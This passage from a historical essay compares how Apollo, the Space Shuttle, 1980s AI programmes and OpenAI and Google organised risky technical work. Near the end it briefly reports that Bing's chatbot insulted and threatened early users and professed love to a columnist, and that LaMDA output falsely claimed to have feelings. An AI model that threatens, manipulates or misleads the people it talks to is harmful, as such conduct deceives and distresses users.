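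Apollo had enormous advantages besides its management, including the more than $19 billion spent on it by the first landing. Blue Streak was also a fairly mature rocket, so failures would probably have begun when the newer upper stages started to fly, whoever was in charge. But a shortage of money doesn't explain rings of different sizes. Europe's next program is better evidence of the effect of management than the comparison with Apollo. Governments replaced ELDO with the European Space Agency, which borrowed heavily from NASA's methods and built the successful Ariane rockets with many of the same countries and industries. They had also learned from Europa, and the French space agency, CNES, writes in *Europa 2 (1971)* that Europa laid the foundations for Ariane.

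### Flying the whole Saturn V at once

Apollo's managers were willing to take some large risks. Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers had planned to test the Saturn V by adding one working stage at a time, much as the Air Force had added subsystems to Atlas. In 1963 George Mueller, the head of NASA's human spaceflight office, decided that the first Saturn V would fly with every stage working. This saved several flights of an expensive rocket, but if the first flight failed, the engineers would have to consider many new parts that might have caused it.

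The first Saturn V flight succeeded. On the second, in April 1968, the rocket vibrated severely, two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart. Engineers traced the causes and tested fixes on the ground, and in December the third Saturn V carried three astronauts around the Moon.

Mueller's gamble depended on very thorough testing before the flights. Von Braun's engineers set off small bombs in engine exhaust to check that an engine could recover from unstable burning. Flying all the stages together immediately exposed problems between them, whereas ELDO did not fire all three stages of its Europa rocket together until more than four years after the rocket's first launch. ELDO's seemingly more cautious stage-by-stage testing delayed the discovery of the most important faults.

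The worst accident in the Apollo programme occurred on 27 January 1967, when a fire in a capsule killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal. The cabin held pressurised pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel. According to Lichtgarn's review of *The Secret of Apollo*, investigators found no flaw in the basic management system, and NASA kept it. Configuration control can confirm that a spacecraft matches its approved design, but people must still judge whether that design is safe.

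### An operational Shuttle

The Space Shuttle was a reusable winged spacecraft with three liquid-fuelled main engines, and two solid-fuel boosters helped lift it off the ground. It first flew in April 1981. In July 1982, after four test flights, President Reagan announced that it would be fully operational from the next flight.

Four successful flights were very weak evidence of safety. A vehicle with a 1 in 10 chance of destruction on each flight would survive four flights about two times in three. Aircraft prototypes typically make dozens or hundreds of test flights before they enter service.

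The Shuttle's main engines showed how much NASA still had to learn. The physicist Richard Feynman examined them in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* for the Rogers Commission, which investigated the 1986 Challenger accident. Engine builders usually test materials first, then components, and then the complete engine. The Shuttle's engine was put together all at once, with relatively little preliminary study of its parts, so faults were expensive to find and fix. NASA wanted each engine to last for 55 missions, but some of the pumps needed replacing after three to six. In about 250,000 seconds of running, the engines had about 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half. The engineers were making progress, as one would expect in a development programme.

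Once the Shuttle was considered operational, it had to meet a demanding schedule. NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990 but managed only nine in 1985, and the Rogers Commission concluded that the effort to increase the flight rate was straining the whole system. Pausing to investigate a puzzling result, which is normal in a test programme, now delayed paying customers and other missions.

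### Challenger and the burden of proof

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Witnesses told the commission investigating the accident that they had felt obliged to prove the launch was unsafe, although flight reviews normally required contractors to prove it was safe.

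O-rings had eroded by varying amounts on earlier flights, and nobody understood why. On one flight, hot gas eroded a third of one ring's radius. Officials argued that this left a "safety factor of three", because in an experiment a ring had failed only when the cut was one radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Engineers designed the beam not to crack at all, so the crack means that the design has failed and there is no safety factor.

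Feynman found the same drift in the rules for the main engines. NASA had adopted an aviation rule under which two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the certified time. When turbine blades began to crack, officials set the limit for all blades at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which an inspection had found the earliest cracks. They then argued that a cracked blade did not count as a failure unless it broke, which turned a question of flight safety into one of maintenance. Feynman accepted that they might have been right about the blades, but he did not think they knew enough to be sure.

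The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the people involved mostly followed the rules, and that engineers as well as managers came to regard O-ring damage as an acceptable risk. Feynman placed more of the blame on managers, who he thought exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". Vaughan's account better explains why the engineers had approved earlier flights despite the seal damage, but the estimates Feynman collected show that managers and engineers judged the overall danger very differently.

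| Risk on each flight | Who estimated it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the Shuttle | NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Loss of the Shuttle | Working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| Main engine failure | NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Main engine failure | Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Main engine failure | Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Main engine failure | An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

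The Shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011, and two of those flights, or about 1 in 68, ended in the loss of the vehicle. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million using the managers' figure and 39% using the engineers'. NASA changed the design after each accident, so the overall rate is an average over several versions, but the managers' estimate of the risk was still far too low. The independent engineer may have been too pessimistic about the main engines, which caused neither loss.

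NASA could have made a better estimate of the boosters' failure rate before Challenger flew. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Of the 270 boosters the Shuttle programme eventually used, one failed disastrously, a rate within his range.

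The Shuttle's record of safe flights falsely reassured managers. Challenger was lost on the programme's twenty-fifth flight. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%, so those successes gave little reason to prefer the managers' estimate. Damaged seals and cracked blades were much more informative, because they showed that the Shuttle was not behaving as its designers had expected. The dead included a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, and in his conclusion, reproduced in Laboratorium (2003), Feynman regretted that NASA had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner.

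### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up during re-entry, again killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had struck and damaged the left wing during launch, which let hot gas into the wing on the way down. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had begun to treat the damage mainly as a maintenance problem, as officials had treated the cracked turbine blades.

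While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had again been expected to prove that the situation was unsafe. It also described pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. The board listed several organisational causes of the accident, including NASA's habit of describing the Shuttle as operational when it was still developmental.

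The label was probably only one cause. NASA had won support for the Shuttle by promising cheap and frequent flights, so its managers would have felt pressure to keep to a timetable whatever they called the vehicle. An experimental label does not guarantee caution either, as the Apollo fire shows. But the label does affect how people respond to results they can't explain. In a test programme, an unexplained result is a reason to stop, whereas an operational service keeps flying unless someone makes a case against it, which is reasonable only if people already understand the vehicle well. The risk of an accident therefore depends partly on whether an organisation understands its technology as well as its declared way of working requires.

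The number of earlier flights is a poor guide to how well engineers understand a vehicle's faults. NASA put astronauts on the third Saturn V straight after a flight with serious faults, but its engineers had found out what went wrong and tested their remedies. When the Shuttle launched for the twenty-fifth time, nobody could yet say why some O-rings eroded more than others.

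## Two government programmes to build machine intelligence, 1982–1993

In the early 1980s Japan and the United States each set out to engineer computers that could reason, see and understand language. Success was much less certain than it had been for the Atlas missile, which the US Air Force made a priority in 1954, when engineers already knew that large rockets could fly. Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Strategic Computing Initiative together spent about $1.4 billion. Both produced useful technology, but neither produced the intelligent machines its sponsors had hoped for.

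Much of the optimism came from expert systems. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge, often as "if … then" rules, and a separate part of the program applies it to each new case. By the mid-1980s the computer maker Digital Equipment estimated that XCON, an expert system for configuring customers' orders, was saving it $40 million a year.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Project in 1982. Engineers from the country's computer manufacturers worked on it at a new central institute, ICOT. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

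ICOT based all its work on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, the computer can identify grandparents from a list of parents and their children and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. *Aim of the Project* describes this kind of inference as the core of future computing. ICOT planned to make inference fast by running many processors in parallel, and to have a working prototype by the end of the project.

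The milestones were fairly flexible. According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the work had three stages, and ICOT planned each in detail only at the end of the previous one, with a budget that depended on what the researchers had achieved. But every stage kept the commitment to logic programming, so the several machines and many programs ICOT built shared one weakness, their dependence on the same untested approach.

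The prototype worked, reaching 100 million logical inferences per second according to the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, which ranks ICOT's work among the best in the world. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the work for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. The project closed in March 1993, a year later than planned. Fast inference had not given computers the everyday knowledge they needed to understand language, and the machines were little used outside the project, partly because ordinary computers were improving quickly.

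### The American plan

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American military, ran the Strategic Computing Initiative. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its support before Roland and Shiman had finished.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid. Research tools and networks formed the base, with microchips above them, then parallel computers, then software for vision, speech, language and expert reasoning. Advances would move up from each layer to the next. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, insisted on military applications at the top because he needed something that Congress and the armed services would pay for. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports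 that Kahn considered specifying applications in advance something of a fool's errand.

The Army would get a driverless vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders plan battles. DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), estimated the cost at $600 million for the first five years. The programme spent $1 billion from 1983 to 1993.

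DARPA set out how much computing the applications would need and how much was available.

| Task | Needed | Available in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating the vehicle | 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second | About 2,000 rules, applied at 50–100 a second |
| Vision for the vehicle | 10–100 billion instructions a second | 30–40 million on the most powerful conventional computers |
| Battle management | 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second | As above |

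The vehicle's vision system therefore needed a computer that was 250 to 3,300 times as fast as the best conventional machine and fit into 15 cubic feet or less. DARPA had calculated these requirements by scaling up laboratory experiments. The calculation assumed that methods that worked in a laboratory would also work outdoors if the computer was fast enough.

DARPA also "interlocked" the schedules, so that the dates for the applications depended on progress in vision, speech and expert systems, which in turn depended on the new computers. Rickover had saved years by building a submarine and its reactor at the same time, but the reactor was a single machine whose physics his engineers largely understood, while DARPA's schedule depended on several methods that nobody had yet invented.

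### How deadlines displaced research

The driverless vehicle is the clearest example of what went wrong. Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable and then raised them by about 20%. They objected, and he settled for a schedule that they still thought too difficult.

In August 1984 DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle. Most of the researchers who were supposed to supply its vision software received their contracts in 1985, and three groups had to wait until 1986. DARPA also added a public demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned. Martin Marietta's engineers could not wait for new research, so they used mostly parts they could buy.

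The vehicle passed its first test, following about a kilometre of road in just under 18 minutes. But shadows, dirt tracked onto the road and the low autumn sun could keep it from finding the edge of the road. The University of Maryland supplied a series of road-following methods. The first sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. The second treated the ground as flat, so it failed on hills. The third worked on hills but not on curves, and the fourth worked on both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

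These results suggested that no single method would work on every road, an important discovery that a research group might have spent a year studying. Martin had to prepare for the next demonstration, so its engineers chose whatever would work on the test track. One of the vehicle's main purposes was to let outside researchers try risky new software, but the engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration, which left little time for that. The pressure for speed also drew attention away from problems best studied slowly, such as how to divide an image into meaningful parts.

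In November 1987 the vehicle reached 20 km/h and steered around plastic bins, meeting its targets. The next day a review panel visited. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University praised the engineers but called the programme "too much demo-driven", and DARPA soon dropped the milestones and ended development. Meeting the targets gave little evidence of whether general-purpose vision was any closer. The work did have some scientific value. That summer, using software from Hughes, the vehicle had become the first autonomous vehicle to choose and drive its own route across open country.

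Expert systems failed in a different way. DARPA wanted a general-purpose version that could handle any subject once a user had loaded the relevant knowledge, and it hired two small Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build one. Teknowledge's system was late and could not combine all the promised abilities. At IntelliCorp, after the lead researcher left, the remaining researchers each worked on one part and nobody made the parts work together.

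Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought the goal itself was unrealistic. He argued that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks and used no general principle that would apply to other tasks. He compared pursuing AI with existing methods to rowing to the moon, where adding rowers does not help.

Budget cuts are not a good explanation for the failures in AI, although some insiders blamed them. Congress and a deficit-reduction law cut the programme sharply in 1986, but funding for AI fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million that year. Funding for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to under $25 million, yet that work made much better progress.

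The main mistake was to begin engineering too early. Once an application has a delivery date, its engineers treat an unsolved research problem as a late component and work around it. The workaround passes the next test, but the problem returns when the requirements get harder. Levin and Maas, who study when a problem is ready for a crash programme, conclude that DARPA misjudged how ready machine intelligence was for one.

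### What the American programme produced

Strategic Computing's greatest technical success was probably in parallel computers. The company Thinking Machines used DARPA money to develop the Connection Machine, which had about 64,000 simple processors. By 1988 its second version could sustain 2 to 10 billion calculations a second on large problems. But such computers were very hard to program, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994. DARPA also paid for a service that let university researchers have their chip designs manufactured. It estimated in 1988 that the programme had helped produce 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees.

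Speech recognition met or exceeded its targets. By 1987 a system at Carnegie Mellon recognised continuous speech from a vocabulary of 1,000 words with 95% accuracy. The pilot's assistant did well in a 1988 demonstration, but DARPA cancelled it before the planned system was complete, leaving only some useful components.

Battle management was the most successful of the three applications. One of its expert systems tracked the readiness of ships in the Pacific and helped assign them to missions, doing in 90 minutes what had taken the fleet's staff about 15 hours. Its developers had installed early versions near the fleet's headquarters and improved them as naval officers used them. The task was also narrow and suited existing methods. A later planning program, DART, helped the military with logistics in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's help in the war alone justified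 all the programme's spending on AI, though the claim is hard to check.

### Neural networks

Carnegie Mellon's researchers could not get enough time on Martin's vehicle, so they asked for one of their own. Kelly objected that there was too little money for a second test vehicle, but DARPA eventually paid for Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. It moved at 10 centimetres a second in its first tests. It had room for graduate students, who could change the software and try again.

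Navlab became a test vehicle for neural networks. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units, so nobody has to write the rules. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a small network to steer by showing it camera images together with a human driver's steering. The university built Navlab's successor with money from a later military programme. That vehicle used neural networks and reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. Roland and Shiman note that Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks.

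Neural networks had been out of favour since 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of the simple networks then in use. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that DARPA supplied most of the federal money for AI, so researchers whose approach DARPA disliked had few other large government sponsors. Small groups kept working on neural networks anyway. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of how to train networks with several layers, and by 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs had a network that could read handwritten postcodes. At DARPA, Schwartz also began to fund some neural-network research after 1987.

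These groups had no vehicle to deliver, so they could work on small problems and learn from failures. But they did not build intelligent machines by 1993 either, and their method became dominant only much later, when companies applied far more computing power and data to it. They are famous because their approach eventually succeeded, while many other small AI groups of the 1980s worked just as freely without lasting results. The main advantage of exploratory research in this case was that it kept work on an unfashionable idea going for little money.

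### Were the programmes misjudged?

Defenders of both programmes can say that they were good research with unrealistic publicity, though this defence is stronger for Japan's programme. ICOT's stated technical aim was to combine logic programming with parallel computing, and it did so. The disappointment came mainly from larger hopes, such as automatic translation, and from the fear abroad that Japan would take over the computer industry. ICOT's more serious mistake was probably to build so much on one style of programming.

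DARPA itself chose the ambitious applications that the American programme promised, wrote their requirements and used them to win money from Congress, so it is fair to judge the programme by them. Roland and Shiman still think it probably spent its money at least as effectively as other government research programmes. That seems reasonable given the computers, speech recognition and trained researchers it produced. But Kahn had wanted to fund much of this research anyway, and the driverless vehicle took money and attention that might have gone to it. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the goals were premature.

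### What a reader could have seen in 1983

Several warning signs were visible in 1983, some of them in DARPA's own plan. The plan needed huge improvements in several technologies at once, and the applications depended on all of them. DARPA admitted that planning and reasoning software, which both the vehicle and the battle management system relied on, was less developed than software for vision or speech. DARPA also did not explain how software from a dozen laboratories would be combined in one machine.

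Earlier AI projects gave further reasons for doubt. The government had stopped funding machine translation in 1966 after early optimism, and DARPA's five-year programme on image understanding had already overrun. MYCIN, an expert system for medical diagnosis, had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, the vehicle's 6,500 rules would have taken about 270 person-years. DARPA was counting on better tools, which did not yet exist, to speed up the work.

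It would have been much harder to predict which parts would fail. DARPA had withdrawn support for speech recognition in 1976 because progress was too slow, while vision researchers had a promising new theory and expert systems were starting to save companies money. A sceptic in 1983 might well have doubted speech recognition, which succeeded, and trusted vision and expert systems, which became the biggest disappointments. Hardly anyone could have known that neural networks would later overtake all the methods in the plan. But a careful reader could have doubted the dates without foreseeing any of this, because the schedule worked only if nearly every part arrived on time.

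## OpenAI, Google and the first large language models, 2017–2022

In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all later chatbots. Three years later a much smaller company, OpenAI, used it to build GPT-3, a program that could translate, answer questions and write news articles after seeing only a few examples. Google had invented the transformer and had more computing power, so its failure to build such a program first is a useful test of how much an institution's way of working matters.

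GPT-3 is a large language model. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. Predicting text well takes some command of grammar and facts, so a good enough predictor can do many other tasks. Researchers also found that the prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase the model's size, its training text and the computing used to train it. Under these patterns, called scaling laws, each tenfold increase in size cuts the error by roughly the same percentage.

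### From a translation test to GPT-3

Earlier translation networks processed a sentence one word at a time, so longer sentences needed more steps in sequence. A transformer processes all the words at once during training, so engineers can spread the training over many processors. For each word, the transformer calculates how relevant the other words are and combines them in proportion to their relevance.

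*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) reported that its larger model trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors and beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than 2 points on a standard 100-point scale. Jakob Uszkoreit suggested the approach, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first versions, Noam Shazeer proposed several central parts, and the others tested variants and rewrote the software. This was close to exploratory mode because a small group ran cheap experiments with no product to deliver, although it had a benchmark to beat.

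OpenAI also began with a small group. In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and two colleagues described the first GPT in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained a transformer on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it further for particular tasks, and it set records on 9 of 12. Four months later Google's BERT did better on a common set of language tests, according to *GPT-1*. Other companies soon built language models too. The model sizes below come from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

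| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | Google | 2017 | 213 million |
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | 2018 | 100 million |
| BERT | Google | 2018 | 300 million |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 2019 | 8 billion |
| T5 | Google | 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion |

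By the time of GPT-3, OpenAI was dividing the work much as in an engineering project. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors. Seven built the large models and the software for training them across many machines, six optimised the computing clusters, and others prepared data, ran tests or studied possible misuse. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that a workshop participant compared work on this scale to large particle accelerator experiments, which need people with many different skills.

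OpenAI had some evidence that a much larger model would be better. Early in 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who also worked with OpenAI, published a paper on scaling laws with Sam McCandlish and other colleagues. Brown and colleagues credit Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would keep improving, and with using the laws to guide decisions about its size and training text. The team also trained seven smaller versions for comparison. The scaling laws, however, predicted only the error in guessing the next word, so nobody could use them to work out whether GPT-3 could do arithmetic or write a believable news story.

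Google was building chatbots in the same years. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, recalls in Patel's interview *25 years at Google* that many employees chatted with an internal one named Meena over lunch during the pandemic. In 2021 Google announced LaMDA, another conversational model, but did not open it to everyone. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a model trained for conversation, free of charge. GPT-3 had come just under three years after the transformer, and ChatGPT, which millions of people used, came two and a half years after GPT-3.

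### One large bet

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, was one of the most successful AI research groups in the world. One of its former researchers tried to explain OpenAI's lead in the essay *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, which describes OpenAI as "an exceptionally engineering focused research company" that cared most about building systems that seem intelligent to their users. Academic machine learning rewards new algorithms, and reviewers often dismiss a paper about building a better system as "just engineering". GPT-3 had no benchmark to win, and comparatively few of its authors had conventional academic careers in machine learning. OpenAI spent heavily on it before anyone knew whether it would work. The former researcher is sure that DeepMind had the skill and the money to do the same.

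The GPT-3 paper supports much of this. Brown and colleagues call their method a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2's. They found that a bug had left some test material in the training text, but did not retrain the model because it would have cost too much. The point about academic careers is weaker. Ilya Sutskever, one of the senior authors, was among the best-known researchers in the field, and Google's transformer team had spent a great deal of time on software.

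David Luan led engineering at OpenAI for more than two years and later led Google's work on large language models. In a 2024 Latent Space interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he recalls that the GPT-2 paper, which he helped write, described the model in about a paragraph. He and Alec Radford, the paper's lead author, expected established researchers to complain that it contained nothing new. While OpenAI was training GPT-3, Luan woke up stressed every day because he assumed Google would finish first. Shazeer had already given a talk about wanting a model with a trillion parameters.

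Luan blames the way Google Brain, one of the company's main AI groups, divided up its processors. Each researcher had a credit to spend on computing, so anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up theirs. He thinks Google would have won easily if it had given Shazeer half of its AI chips. At OpenAI, Luan had pushed people towards a few large goals, whether or not the methods were novel.

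If Luan is right, the credits suited the invention of the transformer much better than they suited GPT-3. A group that needed one machine with eight processors needed permission from few people. But the same freedom made it hard for anyone to gather enough computing power to train a model hundreds of times larger.

Dean partly agrees with Luan. In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, he says he wrote in a one-page memo that it was stupid to split Google's computing and its best people among separate projects at Google Research, Google Brain and DeepMind. The memo led to a single effort, Gemini, around the time Google merged its laboratories in 2023.

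In Luan's account, the credits held Shazeer back, but Shazeer defends them. He told Patel that researchers could pool their credits, and that the system encouraged people to drop ideas that weren't working. When leaders hand out processors, every group has a reason to claim that its project is going well. Shazeer also thinks central direction makes it less likely that five groups will build the same thing, and he wants a mix of the two approaches.

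All three men describe computing power at Google as divided among many people or projects, so that part of the story is fairly reliable. It is less clear how much difference this division made. Luan worked at Google only after leaving OpenAI, and when he gave the interview he was running a start-up that also depended on concentrating on one goal. Despite this division, Google had trained T5, which was seven times the size of GPT-2. Researchers had also built models with 100 billion parameters using a method that Shazeer helped to invent, though these models used only a small fraction of their parameters for each word.

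### AlphaFold 2 and the missing benchmark

DeepMind could also dedicate a team to one hard problem. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had been trying for about 50 years to predict the shape from the chain. Every two years, a contest called CASP gives competitors chains whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind's AlphaFold won in 2018, but it was not accurate enough for many uses, so the team largely redesigned it. In November 2020, six months after the GPT-3 paper, AlphaFold 2 predicted many of the shapes almost as accurately as laboratories could measure them.

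AlphaFold 2 was in some ways closer to engineering mode than GPT-3, because it had a specified goal, a deadline and an independent test. GPT-3 had a large team who divided the work, but nobody had specified what the finished model should be able to do. OpenAI had organised an engineering project to answer an exploratory question: what would happen if a language model became ten times larger?

AlphaFold 2 therefore counts against the idea that DeepMind was too academic for large engineering projects, and fits the essay's point about benchmarks much better. DeepMind would commit to a problem with a score to beat and a good chance of a paper in a leading journal, and GPT-3 offered neither. DeepMind may also have been unable to run many projects of this size at once. It did train large language models later, including Chinchilla, so the laboratories differed largely in when they were willing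 to take the risk.

### Borrowed ideas, search and luck

OpenAI could concentrate on scale partly because others had done the exploratory research. GPT-1 used only the half of the transformer that generates text, a design from an earlier paper that Shazeer co-wrote. When Radford and colleagues replaced the transformer with an older type of network, the model's average score fell by 5.6 points. They also cite earlier researchers who had trained a model on general text before adapting it to a particular task.

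Texas Instruments had benefited similarly from Bell Labs, by licensing the transistor and hiring one of Bell's scientists. Google had published the transformer, so OpenAI did not need a licence, but it also recruited people from Google. Sutskever had worked there, and The Information reported that OpenAI hired at least five more Google AI employees in the months before ChatGPT's release and that they helped to get it ready. OpenAI's success is therefore good evidence that engineering mode works once a promising method exists, but it doesn't show that Google should have worked that way in 2016, before the transformer existed.

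Google also had a business to protect, since it earned most of its money from advertising linked to searches. Established companies often neglect inventions, including their own, that don't suit their existing business. In the mid-1950s, engineers at the American electronics company RCA built a portable transistor radio, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony entered the American market with small radios and for years used technology licensed from RCA.

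The search business better explains why Google delayed releasing a chatbot than why it failed to build GPT-3, because Google could have trained a model of that size without showing it to the public. In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Google co-founder Sergey Brin admits that the company did not take the transformer very seriously or invest enough in computing for it, and that it was "too scared" to release chatbots because they say dumb things.

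OpenAI had much less to lose. According to *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, many people in 2019 thought the company lacked a clear focus. Luan says he had to explain how it differed from a smaller version of Google Brain. March's model of races suggests that having many rivals also gave OpenAI more to gain from taking risks. Its position may therefore have encouraged a large bet as much as its organisation did.

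Luck is hard to rule out in a single case. OpenAI had also put a major effort into software that learned to play the video game Dota 2, and Luan now thinks learning everything from scratch in this way is a poor route to general AI. If language models had stopped improving at 20 billion parameters, GPT-3 would look like an expensive mistake and Google's credits would look like sensible management. The scaling laws made that outcome less likely, but OpenAI still had to build a model much larger than anyone had tested.

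I think how the two companies were organised probably explains a good part of why OpenAI reached GPT-3 first, since people from both point to the same problem at Google.

### Holding back and rushing out

In November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, said it would not be responsible for Google to let people generate material in bulk without controls. Four weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, as O'Brien (2023) recounts in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT*. Dean gives similar reasons for Google's delay. The models got too many facts wrong by the standards of a search engine, which Google's staff applied to chatbots, and they could also say offensive things.

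This caution was probably sincere, but it also suited a company whose main product depended on correct answers. Google's treatment of its staff was less reassuring. O'Brien reports that it had ousted prominent researchers who were studying the risks of language models. In 2022 it also fired an engineer who had published a conversation in which LaMDA's output falsely described it as having feelings.

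By holding back, Google missed the chance to learn what people wanted from a chatbot. Dean says the company did not appreciate how useful a chatbot could be for tasks outside search, such as drafting a note to a vet or summarising a text. Google also temporarily lost its lead. By late 2025 analysts were praising its newest model, and OpenAI had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025).

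Google had also made the opposite mistake with Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles. Brin told the Stanford eCorner audience that he had tried to sell it before it was cheap or polished enough. Once a company has announced a product, he said, spending and outside expectations grow until the company has to deliver by a certain time, whether or not the product is ready.

Something similar happened with chatbots in early 2023. On 6 February Google announced a chatbot named Bard, and the next day Microsoft introduced one in its search engine, Bing, using OpenAI's technology. Google's advertisement for Bard included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot insulted and threatened some early users and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. Within two weeks Microsoft limited the length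 of conversations. The former DeepMind researcher found it "a little chilling" to see financial pressure make companies release powerful technology too early.

The known harm from these two launches was mainly false answers, disturbing conversations and embarrassment. Microsoft could also correct its mistake quickly because it could change the software for every user at once, whereas the Navy had to inspect its submarines one pipe joint at a time. But these chatbots could do little except produce text, so their launches are weak evidence that releasing more capable systems in a hurry is safe.

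It is even harder to say how much harm Google avoided. An earlier public release of LaMDA would have misled some people, and the fired engineer's experience suggests that a few would have believed it was conscious. But withholding LaMDA could protect the public only until another company released something similar, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT about a year and a half after Google announced LaMDA. ChatGPT then put pressure on Google to move faster. By early February 2023, according to a memo O'Brien cites, Google had told one of its AI teams to prioritize a response.

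## Reorganisations at AI companies, 2023–2026

ChatGPT's success in late 2022 led several large companies to organise their AI research around a few main models. Google merged its two main laboratories in 2023 and changed their leadership again in 2026. Meta replaced the organisation behind its Llama models, and Microsoft moved a research group into the division that builds the company's own models. People at OpenAI argued about how much exploratory research the company still allowed. Several well-known scientists left large companies to found start-ups where they could do more exploratory research.

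Judging a reorganisation by the next model the company released can be misleading, because that model may already have been in training when managers made the change.

### Google merges its laboratories

In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, Google combined Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the new unit. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that a single team with Google's computing resources would make faster progress.

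Fortune (2023) described the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind as a sign of closer integration with the rest of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had already stopped counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the category for investments with less immediate effect, and begun to treat its costs as corporate costs. Google Research remained a separate unit and continued to work on subjects such as privacy, quantum computing, health and climate. Google had therefore concentrated its work on large models without putting all its research under one manager.

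In April 2024 Pichai wrote in Google's *Building for our AI future* that the merger had helped speed up work on Gemini, the company's main family of models. He also moved the teams working on responsible AI closer to the people building the models. In *The AI opportunity* (2024), he again gave the pace of progress as his reason for reorganising. In June 2025 he appointed Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, to the new post of chief AI architect, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). His task was to build Gemini into Google's products.

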